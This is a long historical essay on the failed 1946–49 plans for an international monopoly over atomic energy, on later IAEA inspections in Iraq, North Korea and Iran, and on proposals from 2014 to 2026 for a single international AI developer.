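In August the British delegate, Alexander Cadogan, sent Gromyko a list of questions about how this would work. Gromyko answered on 5 September that "periodic" inspections did not mean inspections at fixed intervals, but he did not say whether inspectors could stay in a plant continuously. The commission could start a special investigation if a government's reports looked suspicious, the accounts did not match the fuel, or inspectors noticed something odd. Yet inspectors would normally visit only the plants that governments had declared, and Shils could not see how they would find anything suspicious elsewhere.

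Accounts were a poor safeguard as well, because nobody could measure exactly how much material passed through an enrichment plant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant handles 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year and that its operators can account for it to within 1 per cent. The accounts could be wrong by 50 kilograms even if nobody had cheated. That is roughly the amount of uranium-235 in the Hiroshima bomb, so a government could steal enough for a bomb each year and attribute the loss to measurement error.

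The majority also raised the familiar objection that a country could lawfully build up fissile material and then leave the agreement. The consultants had rejected the same kind of system in 1946, and Gromyko gave no argument that they had been wrong.

He did give a general reply to people who worried about violations, telling the Security Council in 1948 that governments sign international agreements even though a country might break any of them. But most agreements can survive a few violations, whereas a country that secretly built even a few atomic bombs after its rivals had destroyed theirs would have gained an enormous advantage.

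The Americans considered how to present the disagreement. Two days after Gromyko's speech, Frederick Osborn, the deputy American delegate, told Washington that the UNAEC might have to send both plans to the Security Council as alternatives. In August Gromyko asked the other delegates to discuss the points on which the two sides agreed. Instead, they adopted a Canadian resolution stating that his proposals were not an adequate basis for effective control.

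Shils thought the majority should have taken Gromyko up on this, although it would probably have led nowhere. He also blamed the Americans for never working out a faster timetable for giving up their bombs while other countries came under control. When the UNAEC re-examined the Soviet proposals in early 1948, the two sides agreed only that an international body with international staff should exercise some control, and that no state should make or have atomic bombs.

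Shils was less convincing about why the Soviets had been so evasive. He suggested that their leaders had not understood the bomb's importance, but Stalin's crash programme to build one, which was secret when Shils wrote, makes that unlikely.

### World government

Other critics thought the plan took too little sovereignty from states. In November 1945 Albert Einstein called on the United States to give the secret of the bomb to a world government, which he hoped the Americans, British and Soviets would found together. Two years later he criticised the United States for refusing to renounce the bomb until other countries accepted its terms for control. Bertrand Russell argued in *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946) that only an international government with "a monopoly of serious armed force" could permanently end great wars. The United World Federalists, an American group founded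 in 1947, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation that could make and enforce laws against war.

The federalists' best argument concerned enforcement. If a great power seized the Authority's plants on its territory, the other powers could only threaten it with war, which the plan was supposed to prevent. A world government could in principle arrest the officials responsible instead of attacking their country. The federalists could also point out that countries at war would start building bombs again, whatever they had signed in peacetime.

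A police force able to arrest Soviet ministers in Moscow would have had to be stronger than the Soviet army. States that would not let a foreign body run their reactors were even less likely to give it their armed forces. Four leading Soviet scientists replied to Einstein in 1947 that world government would be a cover for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies. Gromyko made a similar objection to the Authority. Russell was prepared to pressure the Soviet Union to join a world government, even at the risk of war.

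The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr answered the federalists in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He argued that "governments are not created by fiat" and that they have only limited power to hold a community together. People obey a government mostly because they already share loyalties, habits and some idea of justice. The American Constitution, which the federalists liked to cite, was meant to form "a more perfect Union" among states that had already fought a war together. Niebuhr doubted that fear of the bomb could replace such ties, since people who fear destruction soon come to fear a particular enemy.

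Niebuhr was writing about world government, but his argument also applies to the Authority. A mixed staff could watch over plutonium only if governments trusted it, and in 1947 they did not. The consultants had hoped that working together would create some of this trust.

Later events in Europe offer some support to both sides. In 1952 six western European countries placed their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority, seven years after some of them had been at war with each other. This shows that states can accept strong joint institutions before they fully trust one another. But the six were on the same side in the Cold War, and they could expect American help if the experiment failed.

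### The defenders' answers

Supporters of the plan replied that states would give up their powers in only one field. The Authority could not tax anyone, raise an army or tell a government how to run its schools. The UNAEC wanted the treaty to settle the most political questions before the Authority took over anything, so that the Authority's board would have less to decide. These limits were a good answer to fears of world government by stealth, but a weaker answer to the Soviet fear about electricity, since energy affects every other industry.

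They could also point to the atomic work that would stay in national hands. But the UNAEC was more cautious about power stations than the consultants were. It would allow national stations that used denatured fuel only if denaturing proved technically feasible.

Baruch himself replied in a speech in October 1946 that "every treaty involves some diminution of absolute national sovereignty", and that nations sign treaties freely because they gain from them. Wu comments that Baruch could also have mentioned the right to withdraw. But withdrawing from a monopoly is harder than withdrawing from an ordinary treaty. A country that left an inspection agreement could send the inspectors home and keep its plants, whereas one that left the Authority would have had to give up atomic energy or seize plants it did not own.

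The defenders' strongest argument was that states would lose much of their freedom of action anyway. In an arms race, each country has to spend heavily on weapons and keep more of its science secret, and its survival depends partly on a rival's decisions. Oppenheimer doubted that any course open to the United States could give its people the security they had known in the past. If he was right, no state could still have full sovereignty of the old kind.

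This argument assumes that the monopoly would have prevented the arms race. A government that doubted this would have weighed the certain loss of its plants against an uncertain gain in safety.

### Oppenheimer's assessment

By January 1948 Oppenheimer no longer expected the plan to succeed in the near future, but he still thought its principles were right. In atomic energy, he wrote, the United States had wanted to end secrecy and national rivalry and leave governments with no legal right to intervene. He acknowledged that these ideas were related to those of world government advocates. American policy had been conservative only on punishment, because it had to rely on other countries to defend the victims of a violation.

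He thought a ban on atomic weapons with more modest inspection might have been worth having if the rival were more open. But secrecy and police control were normal in the Soviet Union even in matters unrelated to atomic energy, and he expected a partial system there to increase suspicion. He therefore thought the nature of the Soviet state made ownership necessary. However, the same secrecy made the Soviet Union unlikely to accept the plan.

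Oppenheimer blamed the failure mostly, but not entirely, on Soviet refusal. The Americans had spent so much effort settling their own policy that they had done little to influence Soviet leaders directly. Leaving the matter to delegates at the United Nations had made real agreement less likely. The United States was also asking for Soviet confidence on atomic energy while treating the Soviet Union as an opponent everywhere else. However, he saw little evidence that a quicker or more generous American approach would have worked.

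He also noticed that neither the Americans nor anyone else had yet had to reconcile the plan with their own security, customs and advantages. These problems had not become serious, which he wrote reflected "the lack of reality of all discussions to date". His point applies to the ten votes for the second report. Most of the governments that supported it had no bombs or large atomic plants to give up, and the one that had both did not expect to hand them over soon.

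### Endorsement and deadlock

The UNAEC reported in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse, and the Security Council passed its reports to the General Assembly. American, British and Canadian delegates had already planned a resolution endorsing the majority's work, according to a letter published by the US State Department. On 4 November the Assembly approved the findings of the first report and the specific proposals of the second, by forty votes to six with four abstentions. Most of the world's governments had endorsed an international monopoly over the dangerous parts of atomic energy, but the Assembly could not make the Soviet Union join one.

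The same resolution asked the UNAEC's six permanent members to find out whether they had any basis for agreement. Their talks began on 9 August 1949, and the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) contains the records. To avoid repeating old speeches, Cadogan drew up a list of topics, with the control system first and the ban on atomic weapons fourth. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected to the order because he saw no reason for control without a ban. Cadogan replied that countries with atomic weapons needed protection before they would give them up.

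The two sides had moved slightly closer. Gromyko had originally demanded that the ban come first. Tsarapkin wanted separate conventions on the ban and on control, but said they should take effect at the same time. The other side agreed to discuss the ban first, but still insisted on international management and free access, which the Soviet Union continued to refuse.

On 29 August, less than two weeks after that exchange, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. By late October the six had met ten times without agreeing. The five members other than the Soviet Union then stated that they put world security first and were prepared to accept changes to traditional sovereignty for its sake, while the Soviet Union put its own sovereignty first. This fairly described their votes, although the American law against sharing atomic information was still in force. The Soviet delegate walked out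 of the talks in January 1950 over which government should represent China.

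## What replaced the plan after 1949, and what its inspections found

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly on which the Baruch Plan's bargain depended. Under the plan, the United States would eventually have given up its atomic weapons, and all other countries would have agreed never to make any. After the test, the United States and the Soviet Union would have had to disarm together, each trusting inspectors to find anything the other had kept back.

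Checking a ban on atomic weapons became harder every year. The American stockpile grew from about 170 bombs at the end of 1949 to more than 1,000 in 1953. Inspectors would have had to work out from old plant records how much fissile material each country had ever made, and an error of 1 per cent in a stock of 1,000 bombs would have amounted to ten bombs. In May 1955 the Soviet government conceded in its own disarmament proposal that a state could make atomic weapons beyond the reach of any international control. The General Assembly had already dissolved the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1952.

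### National plants under inspection

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a smaller plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give some uranium and fissile material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The agency would own a stock of fuel, but nations would run the plants.

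The IAEA opened in July 1957. Its statute allows it to store fissile material and to ask members to deposit any plutonium they do not need. Even this limited form of ownership came to little. The US Congress preferred to supply other countries directly under bilateral agreements, and the IAEA became mainly an inspectorate and a promoter of nuclear power. Atoms for Peace also trained thousands of foreign scientists, some of whom later worked on secret weapons programmes in their own countries.

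The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, made inspection of national plants the general rule. Members without nuclear weapons may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under IAEA checks. Barnard and colleagues had rejected such a system in 1946. The NPT also allowed five states to keep their bombs.

### Counting declared material

IAEA safeguards work much like a stocktake in a warehouse. The operator of a plant records every delivery and shipment, and inspectors check the records against their own measurements. At intervals they calculate:

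material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is almost never exactly zero, so inspectors compare it with the error they expect from the instruments. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show if anyone has opened a container.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, and within a year if it still needs enriching.

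Nuclear material is harder to account for as a liquid or gas in pipes than as fuel rods, which are easy to count. In January 2003 Japanese officials announced that they could not account for 206 of the roughly 6,900 kilograms of plutonium that the Tokai reprocessing plant had handled since 1977. They later recalculated the gap as 59 kilograms, still more than seven significant quantities. Hardly anyone thinks Japan stole the plutonium, but the same gap reported by a government that its neighbours feared could have started a crisis.

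The consultants were too pessimistic about staffing. They cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant, and the IAEA has roughly that many for the whole world. It needs fewer partly because it uses cameras and seals, and partly because it does not track where every scientist and technician works, as the consultants thought necessary. Even so, no state is known to have built a bomb from material it secretly removed from a plant while the IAEA was inspecting it.

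### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In the 1980s inspectors visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year, counted the fuel for its research reactors and found nothing missing. Elsewhere on the site, in buildings Iraq had not declared, scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb.

The inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. Iraq had been building a large plant at Tarmiya to separate uranium isotopes with magnets. The consultants had worried that inspectors would miss a new technology, but the method they missed in Iraq was one the Manhattan Project had used at Oak Ridge. The United States had since published much of the method, considering it obsolete.

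Iraq had also planned to divert material it had declared to inspectors. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to make one bomb from the highly enriched fuel of its research reactors before the inspectors noticed. Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991.

Iraq's undeclared plants are poor evidence for the consultants' claim that inspectors would struggle to prove what a plant was for. In July 1991 Iraq admitted to the programme and called it peaceful, but failing to declare the work was a breach whatever its purpose. For hidden plants, the NPT therefore already works like a possession rule. The inspectors had missed the plants because they had no practical way to look for them, and an international monopoly with equally weak rights of search would have missed them too.

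An international monopoly would have made some of Iraq's nuclear programme harder to disguise. Iraq got uranium from a phosphate plant at Al Qaim. Ordinary safeguards impose few requirements on uranium at that stage, since full accounting starts only when it is pure enough for fuel or enrichment. Under the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, a national uranium works would have been a violation as soon as it opened.

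### The Additional Protocol and North Korea

In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement intended to help inspectors find what a state has not declared. A state that accepts it must report much more, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings on a site where they are already working. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories can test for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium.

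The protocol is in force in more than 140 states. It is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it. It also brings back much of the intrusion that ownership was supposed to avoid, because inspectors now ask about factories and laboratories that hold no nuclear material.

North Korea had already shown that good detection is not enough. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT.

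Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea stayed in the NPT and let inspectors monitor about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. In December 2002 it expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty the following month, extracted the plutonium, and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Franck Report had warned of this course in 1945. The inspectors gave prompt warning, but no government was willing to use force to stop North Korea.

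### Iran and the question of purpose

In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied on a promise of peaceful use. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the NPT, but Iran had, and the purpose of Iran's enrichment programme has been disputed for more than twenty years.

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran said the plant was to make fuel for power stations. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) explains that merely possessing such a plant would have been a clear violation of the Baruch Plan. The NPT allowed Iran to continue with the plant under inspection.

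A use rule works particularly badly for enrichment because most of the work is the same for either purpose. The only power reactor running at Bushehr, in Iran, uses uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent uranium-235, while a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent. By the standard formula for separation work, and assuming waste with 0.3 per cent uranium-235, Bushehr's fuel has already had about 65 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has had about 97 per cent of it.

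A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers partly avoided the question of purpose by setting numerical limits. Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it and run about 5,000 centrifuges. Inspectors could check these limits with instruments. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits until 2019, a year after the United States left the agreement. Iran then exceeded them one by one, and in 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent.

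By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, which fits a warning by the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) says there is "no credible civilian justification" for so much. But the NPT sets no limit on enrichment, and Iran still calls its programme peaceful. American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb, but the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants three months later.

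The consultants had predicted that a rival's lawful plant would frighten a government even when inspectors found nothing wrong. In Iran's case, the inspectors could count the uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, which gave Iran's enemies a precise measure of how close it was to a bomb.

The attack also ended the inspectors' counting of Iran's uranium. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. As of November 2026 they had still not seen the plant and did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three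 enrichment plants known to be working, but Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

A second war began on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, and in June Iran and the United States agreed to negotiate a final settlement by 17 August. They missed that date, and fighting broke out again in September. Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026) reports that in early December Iran's foreign minister still said diplomacy was possible, but wanted the United States to meet seven demands or take steps to build confidence first.

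Since the strikes of June 2025, Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites, though it has sometimes let them into undamaged ones such as the Bushehr power station. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also worried about leaks, since the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its programme. This may be an excuse, but a government that expects air raids has a reason to keep inspectors out even if it has no bomb programme, because an attacker could use a list of declared sites to choose targets.

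On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. After the board did this in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work and then imposed sanctions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action is unlikely this time because Russia and China, which both have vetoes, voted against the referral. The veto over punishment had seemed a secondary issue in 1946, but it now protects Iran, even though Iran has no veto itself.

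### Fewer nuclear powers than people feared

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. There are nine today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan explored making a bomb and stopped.

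Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium, and none has built a bomb. This is the best evidence against the consultants' pessimism about national rivalry.

Inspection probably helped, since a country is more likely to do without a bomb if it has some assurance that its neighbours are doing the same. It is less clear how much credit inspection deserves, because many of the countries that held back had an American promise of protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop.

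The consultants' plan was also meant to leave no nation with bombs, rather than just keep the number of nuclear powers small. Williams counted 27,000 bombs in the world in 2005.

The restraint may also be weakening. In *Taking a sledgehammer to the nuclear nonproliferation regime* (2026), the physicist Frank von Hippel and the former Iranian negotiator Seyed Hossein Mousavian argue that the NPT is fraying, and that any country facing threats like those against Iran would want its own deterrent. Mintz and Sharp point out in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (2026) that the United States demands that Iran enrich no uranium while apparently tolerating the spread of enrichment elsewhere.

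### Partial forms of shared ownership

A few arrangements have moved some part of the nuclear industry out of purely national hands.

| Arrangement | What left national hands | What stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom, 1957 | Legal title to civilian fissile material | The plants, the right to use the material, and everything for defence |
| Urenco, 1970 | Sole control of enrichment, which three governments share | Plants on national soil and national staff with the know-how |
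| Eurodif, 1973 | Shares in a French enrichment plant, and part of its output | The technology and the running of the plant, in French hands |
| IAEA fuel bank, opened 2017 | A reserve of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Every enrichment plant, and the right to build more |
| Gulf consortium, proposed | Sole Iranian control of enrichment | Probably the host's physical control of the plant |

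Euratom, the European atomic energy community, comes closest in legal form to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan because it owns the civilian fissile material in its member states. But whoever properly holds the material has an unlimited right to use it, so Euratom's ownership changes little in practice. It also did not stop France, a founding member, from testing a bomb in 1960.

Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up to enrich uranium with centrifuges, is a more serious case of joint control, but it also had the worst leak. In the early 1970s a Pakistani engineer, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked on its centrifuges for a Dutch subcontractor. He took designs home for Pakistan's bomb programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It is harder to stop engineers from taking away what they know about a machine than to guard and account for uranium.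 An Atomic Development Authority with staff from dozens of countries would have had the same problem on a larger scale.

Iran bought a share in Eurodif in the 1970s, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it thought it was owed. Iranian officials have since cited this as a reason for Iran to have its own enrichment plants.

The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to reduce countries' need to enrich their own uranium. A country whose supplier cuts it off for political reasons can buy low-enriched uranium from the bank. However, the bank holds only about enough to fill one large reactor, and several developing countries were wary of it because they feared losing their right to enrich.

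Negotiators over Iran's nuclear program have often returned to the idea of a joint enrichment plant. Iran's chief negotiator offered to share enrichment technology with other Gulf states as early as 2005, according to Responsible Statecraft. Von Hippel and Mousavian proposed a regional consortium in 2023. In May 2025 Iran suggested one with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program*. The United States presented its own version on 31 May, two weeks before the bombing.

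The Washington Institute's *An “Enrichment Consortium” Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* calls such consortiums "face-saving steps rather than cure-alls". Much depends on where the plant is. If it were in Iran, Saudi and Emirati engineers would probably notice more than visiting inspectors, but Iran could expel them and keep the centrifuges. Their expulsion would at least be an unmistakable warning, much as the seizure of an Authority plant would have been under the consultants' plan. If the plant were outside Iran, Iran could not seize it but would depend on foreigners for fuel, as it did with Eurodif.

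### What a full monopoly might have changed

Nobody has tried a full monopoly, so its effect on these cases can only be inferred. It would probably have made the least difference in Iraq, where inspectors needed the right to search more than they needed a clearer rule. It could have mattered more in North Korea and Iran. The North Korean fuel rods and Iran's 60 per cent uranium would have been illegal in national hands from the start, and after the discovery of Natanz in 2002 the only dispute would have been over how to respond.

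That last question would have been no easier to answer under a monopoly, because other governments would still have had to choose between sanctions, which a veto might block, and an attack. The comparison also assumes that these countries would have joined the monopoly and stayed in it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, even though it would have let them keep their plants.

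## Proposals for a single international AI developer, 2014 to 2026

Researchers began discussing a joint international AI developer well before any company had a system that seemed to need one. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how governments might handle AI that far surpassed people in almost every intellectual field. He suggested that many countries could support a joint project. If well funded, it might succeed first even if nobody could monitor every rival, since a hidden rival would have to stay small. Bostrom cited the International Space Station and CERN's largest collider as precedents, but noted that countries had joined those mainly to share costs. A country that expected to build superintelligence alone would have much less reason to join.

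### How AI differs from atomic energy

In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe studied the atomic proposals for lessons about AI. They chose the case partly because officials had taken the technology seriously from the start and many people had thought it threatened humanity's survival. But they also listed ways in which atomic energy in the 1940s was a poor guide to AI:

- Governments funded and controlled early atomic work, while private companies develop most AI.
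- Governments kept atomic technology secret, while AI research is international and largely public.
- Few places used atomic energy before 1951 and nobody knew what it was worth. AI is already valuable, businesses use it all over the world, and newcomers can enter the field more cheaply.
- Anyone can see why a bomb is dangerous. The risk of accidents with AI is subtler, and can sound fantastic.
- Accidents are probably easier to prevent with bombs and reactors, which do not learn or adapt.
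- Outsiders can detect nuclear tests and missiles more easily than AI projects, and controlling nuclear supplies disrupts less of industry.
- Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.

The diplomats of 1946 had just lived through a world war and knew what the bomb had done to two cities, whereas governments may have to act on AI without such a vivid warning. But Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers of 2021 knew more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and had less incompatible economic systems.

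Most of these differences make a monopoly harder to create. The Atomic Development Authority would have taken over an industry that barely existed outside the United States, whereas an AI authority would have to take work away from companies with many customers and shareholders. The last difference could make a monopoly harder or easier to create, because if more AI always brings more power, states have a stronger motive to cheat but also more to fear from a race that never levels off.

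Unlike Zaidi and Dafoe, Emery-Xu and colleagues think AI's physical infrastructure may be easier to control than that of nuclear weapons, because so few firms can make the most advanced chips. Each side has a point. Advanced chips come from fewer sources than uranium, which prospectors found in many countries, but far more businesses need chips than ever needed uranium. Emery-Xu and colleagues also think that AI might become concentrated in a few hands without any treaty, which atomic technology showed little sign of doing.

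Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the failure of the Baruch Plan, since it is a single case and one large shock might have changed the result. They rely more on how officials reasoned and reacted than on the outcome. The next best comparison they suggest is a series of proposals between 1920 and 1945 to put aviation under international control.

### The proposals of 2023

In April 2023 the British investor Ian Hogarth described an "island" for AI in the *Financial Times*. He was worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Researchers who wanted to build AGI would have to work in a highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw all other attempts to build it, and a system could leave the island only after its makers had proved it safe. Two months later the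 British government appointed Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce, but it did not adopt his idea.

That October, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would share the benefits and enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Companies could still build narrow AI systems for particular tasks, much as the atomic consultants had left medical tracers and small reactors to individual nations. Hausenloy and his co-authors did not discuss how to win political support for the moratorium or what rules would enforce it, whereas the consultants of 1946 had tried to explain how the Authority would find a secret mine.

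Other proposals would create an international developer but leave others free to develop advanced AI. In July 2023 Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and make it available to countries that could not afford their own. They mention the Atomic Development Authority as a model, along with the IAEA's fuel bank and Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries. Unlike the Authority, the Collaborative would have no exclusive rights. They suggest that countries might earn access to its technology by accepting limits on their own AI, so access would be a reward for joining a separate control system.

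Ho and colleagues point out that an AI system good enough to repair weak points in a country's power grid could probably also help someone attack the grid, so by sharing AI the Collaborative might spread the danger along with the benefits. The Atomic Development Authority would have faced a milder version of this problem because it would have handed out only denatured fuel, whereas nobody has found a reliable equivalent safeguard for general-purpose AI models.

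Most projects called a "CERN for AI" would also add a public developer to the private ones. Belfield cites a news report from July 2024 that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had signalled support for a €100 billion version. Ho and colleagues use CERN as the model for a different body, an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together researchers, with access to the leading companies' models, to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse.

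A public developer could give more countries access to AI and make them less afraid of falling behind. But if the danger comes from a race, a public developer adds another competitor. Hogarth's island and MAGIC would ban competing developers, so unlike a CERN for AI, they need a way to find and stop anyone who breaks the ban.

Work on international AI institutions does not usually start from either kind of developer. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that scholars also borrow from civil aviation, climate science, health partnerships and financial standards, and that several proposals combine features of different bodies.

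### Who governs, and at what stage

Emery-Xu and colleagues gave the monopoly option its name in a 2024 article that sorts ways of governing a technology by who enforces the rules and at what stage: development, proliferation (the spread of the technology to others) or deployment (its use).

| Stage | Professions and companies | States | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | "Asilomar": researchers agree on limits to their own work | National verification: states cap the technology and retaliate against those that do not | International verification: an agency monitors development |
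| Proliferation | Norms about what to publish | Non-proliferation regime | International Monopoly |
| Deployment | Voluntary standards | National standards | International regulation |

Asilomar is the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed in 1975 on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. An international monopoly appears under proliferation because it limits the number of actors with the technology to one. It would also make it easier to limit development, since a developer with no rivals could slow down whenever it wanted.

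People who think AI is very dangerous tend to prefer early rules, which leave more chances to catch a mistake. States may also accept stricter rules while they are unsure who will win a race. Once a state is confident of winning, it has less reason to give up its lead. The American officials who expected the atomic monopoly to last for years reasoned in much the same way.

For military AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues reject relying on researchers to police one another or on national standards. Researchers can shame a colleague, but they cannot stop a government that wants a weapon. National standards are too weak, partly because governments often exempt their own defence work. The remaining options are a non-proliferation regime with agreed norms of use; verified limits; an international monopoly; and domination by a single actor.

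They consider the non-proliferation regime the most feasible because it lets the leading states keep what they have. However, it would be enough only if those states eventually had little to gain from taking further risks. This happened with nuclear weapons, where one more warhead eventually made little difference. If AI never reaches that point, non-proliferation would limit how many countries take dangerous risks but would not stop the remaining ones from taking them.

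The United States and the European Union could create a monopoly without an agreed takeover of the chip supply chain, by pooling their resources and getting so far ahead that nobody else would try to catch up. The countries left behind would not have to consent, which makes this approach hard to distinguish from domination by a bloc.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest ways to guard against misuse of the monopoly. Its computers might require cryptographic keys from several powers before they could start training a model. Or the monopoly could put its data centres in a vulnerable location, where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons. The atomic consultants had a similar aim when they proposed spreading the Authority's plants among rival countries, though they relied on each country's ability to seize a plant on its own territory.

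### Have major powers ever accepted such limits?

Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that verified limits would work for AI, largely because they find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. They discuss two apparent exceptions besides the Biological Weapons Convention. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, where few people thought they would be much use. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences when they barely worked, and the United States withdrew once the defences looked more promising.

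Besides limiting deployment, as they describe, the 1972 treaty prohibited the development and testing of missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. This does not refute their claim, since the technology was still unimpressive, but it shows that two rivals could agree to restrict development as well as use.

Their article ends with a list of arms control treaties since 1868, and they say none is a precedent. The best counterexample on the list is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy capped their total battleship tonnage, scrapped many battleships and stopped building new ones for most of a decade. They also limited the size and guns of future ships, which restricted development. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power, and few admirals thought aircraft or submarines could replace them.

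The treaty had no inspectors, however, and hardly needed them, because a battleship takes years to build and is difficult to hide. All five countries also kept a fleet. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed two years later.

Two later treaties fit the article's claim about substitutes but contradict its statement that there is no precedent for invasive monitoring of great powers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and each let the other station inspectors permanently outside one of its missile factories. They could give up these missiles because they had others that could reach the same targets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 prohibits even the development of chemical weapons, and its inspectors visit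 sites in the United States, Russia and China, which all have nuclear weapons as a substitute.

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) limited nuclear weapons themselves, for which neither superpower had a substitute. Emery-Xu and colleagues list it as relying on "national technical means", such as satellites, but it also provided for on-site inspections. Under the treaty, each side kept thousands of warheads and could still design new ones.

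Their claim therefore holds in a narrow form. Major powers have not accepted inspections to enforce a ban on developing a decisive weapon that they could not replace. But they have limited their most important weapons and let in foreign inspectors, sometimes both at once. With so many conditions, only a few treaties could have disproved the claim. The claim may also be circular, since a weapon may look unimportant in hindsight because countries gave it up.

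The lack of precedent also does not favour a monopoly over verified limits. No major power has handed a decisive weapon to an international body, and the one detailed plan to do so failed. Emery-Xu and colleagues concluded that it was too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly would be most feasible for AI, and recommended measures that would help with all three, such as tracking advanced chips.

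Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list a monopoly like the one proposed in 1946 as one of several options, and say it faces some of the same obstacles as the atomic plans. They are more hopeful about joint research on AI safety, which they think could succeed even if everything else failed.

### Three designs from 2025 and 2026

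Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, published the most detailed recent design for a joint developer, which it calls "Intelsat for AGI", in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, wants nobody to build superintelligence for now, and its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets out how to stop anyone from doing so. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom would leave AGI development to one or more companies and open them to investors from around the world.

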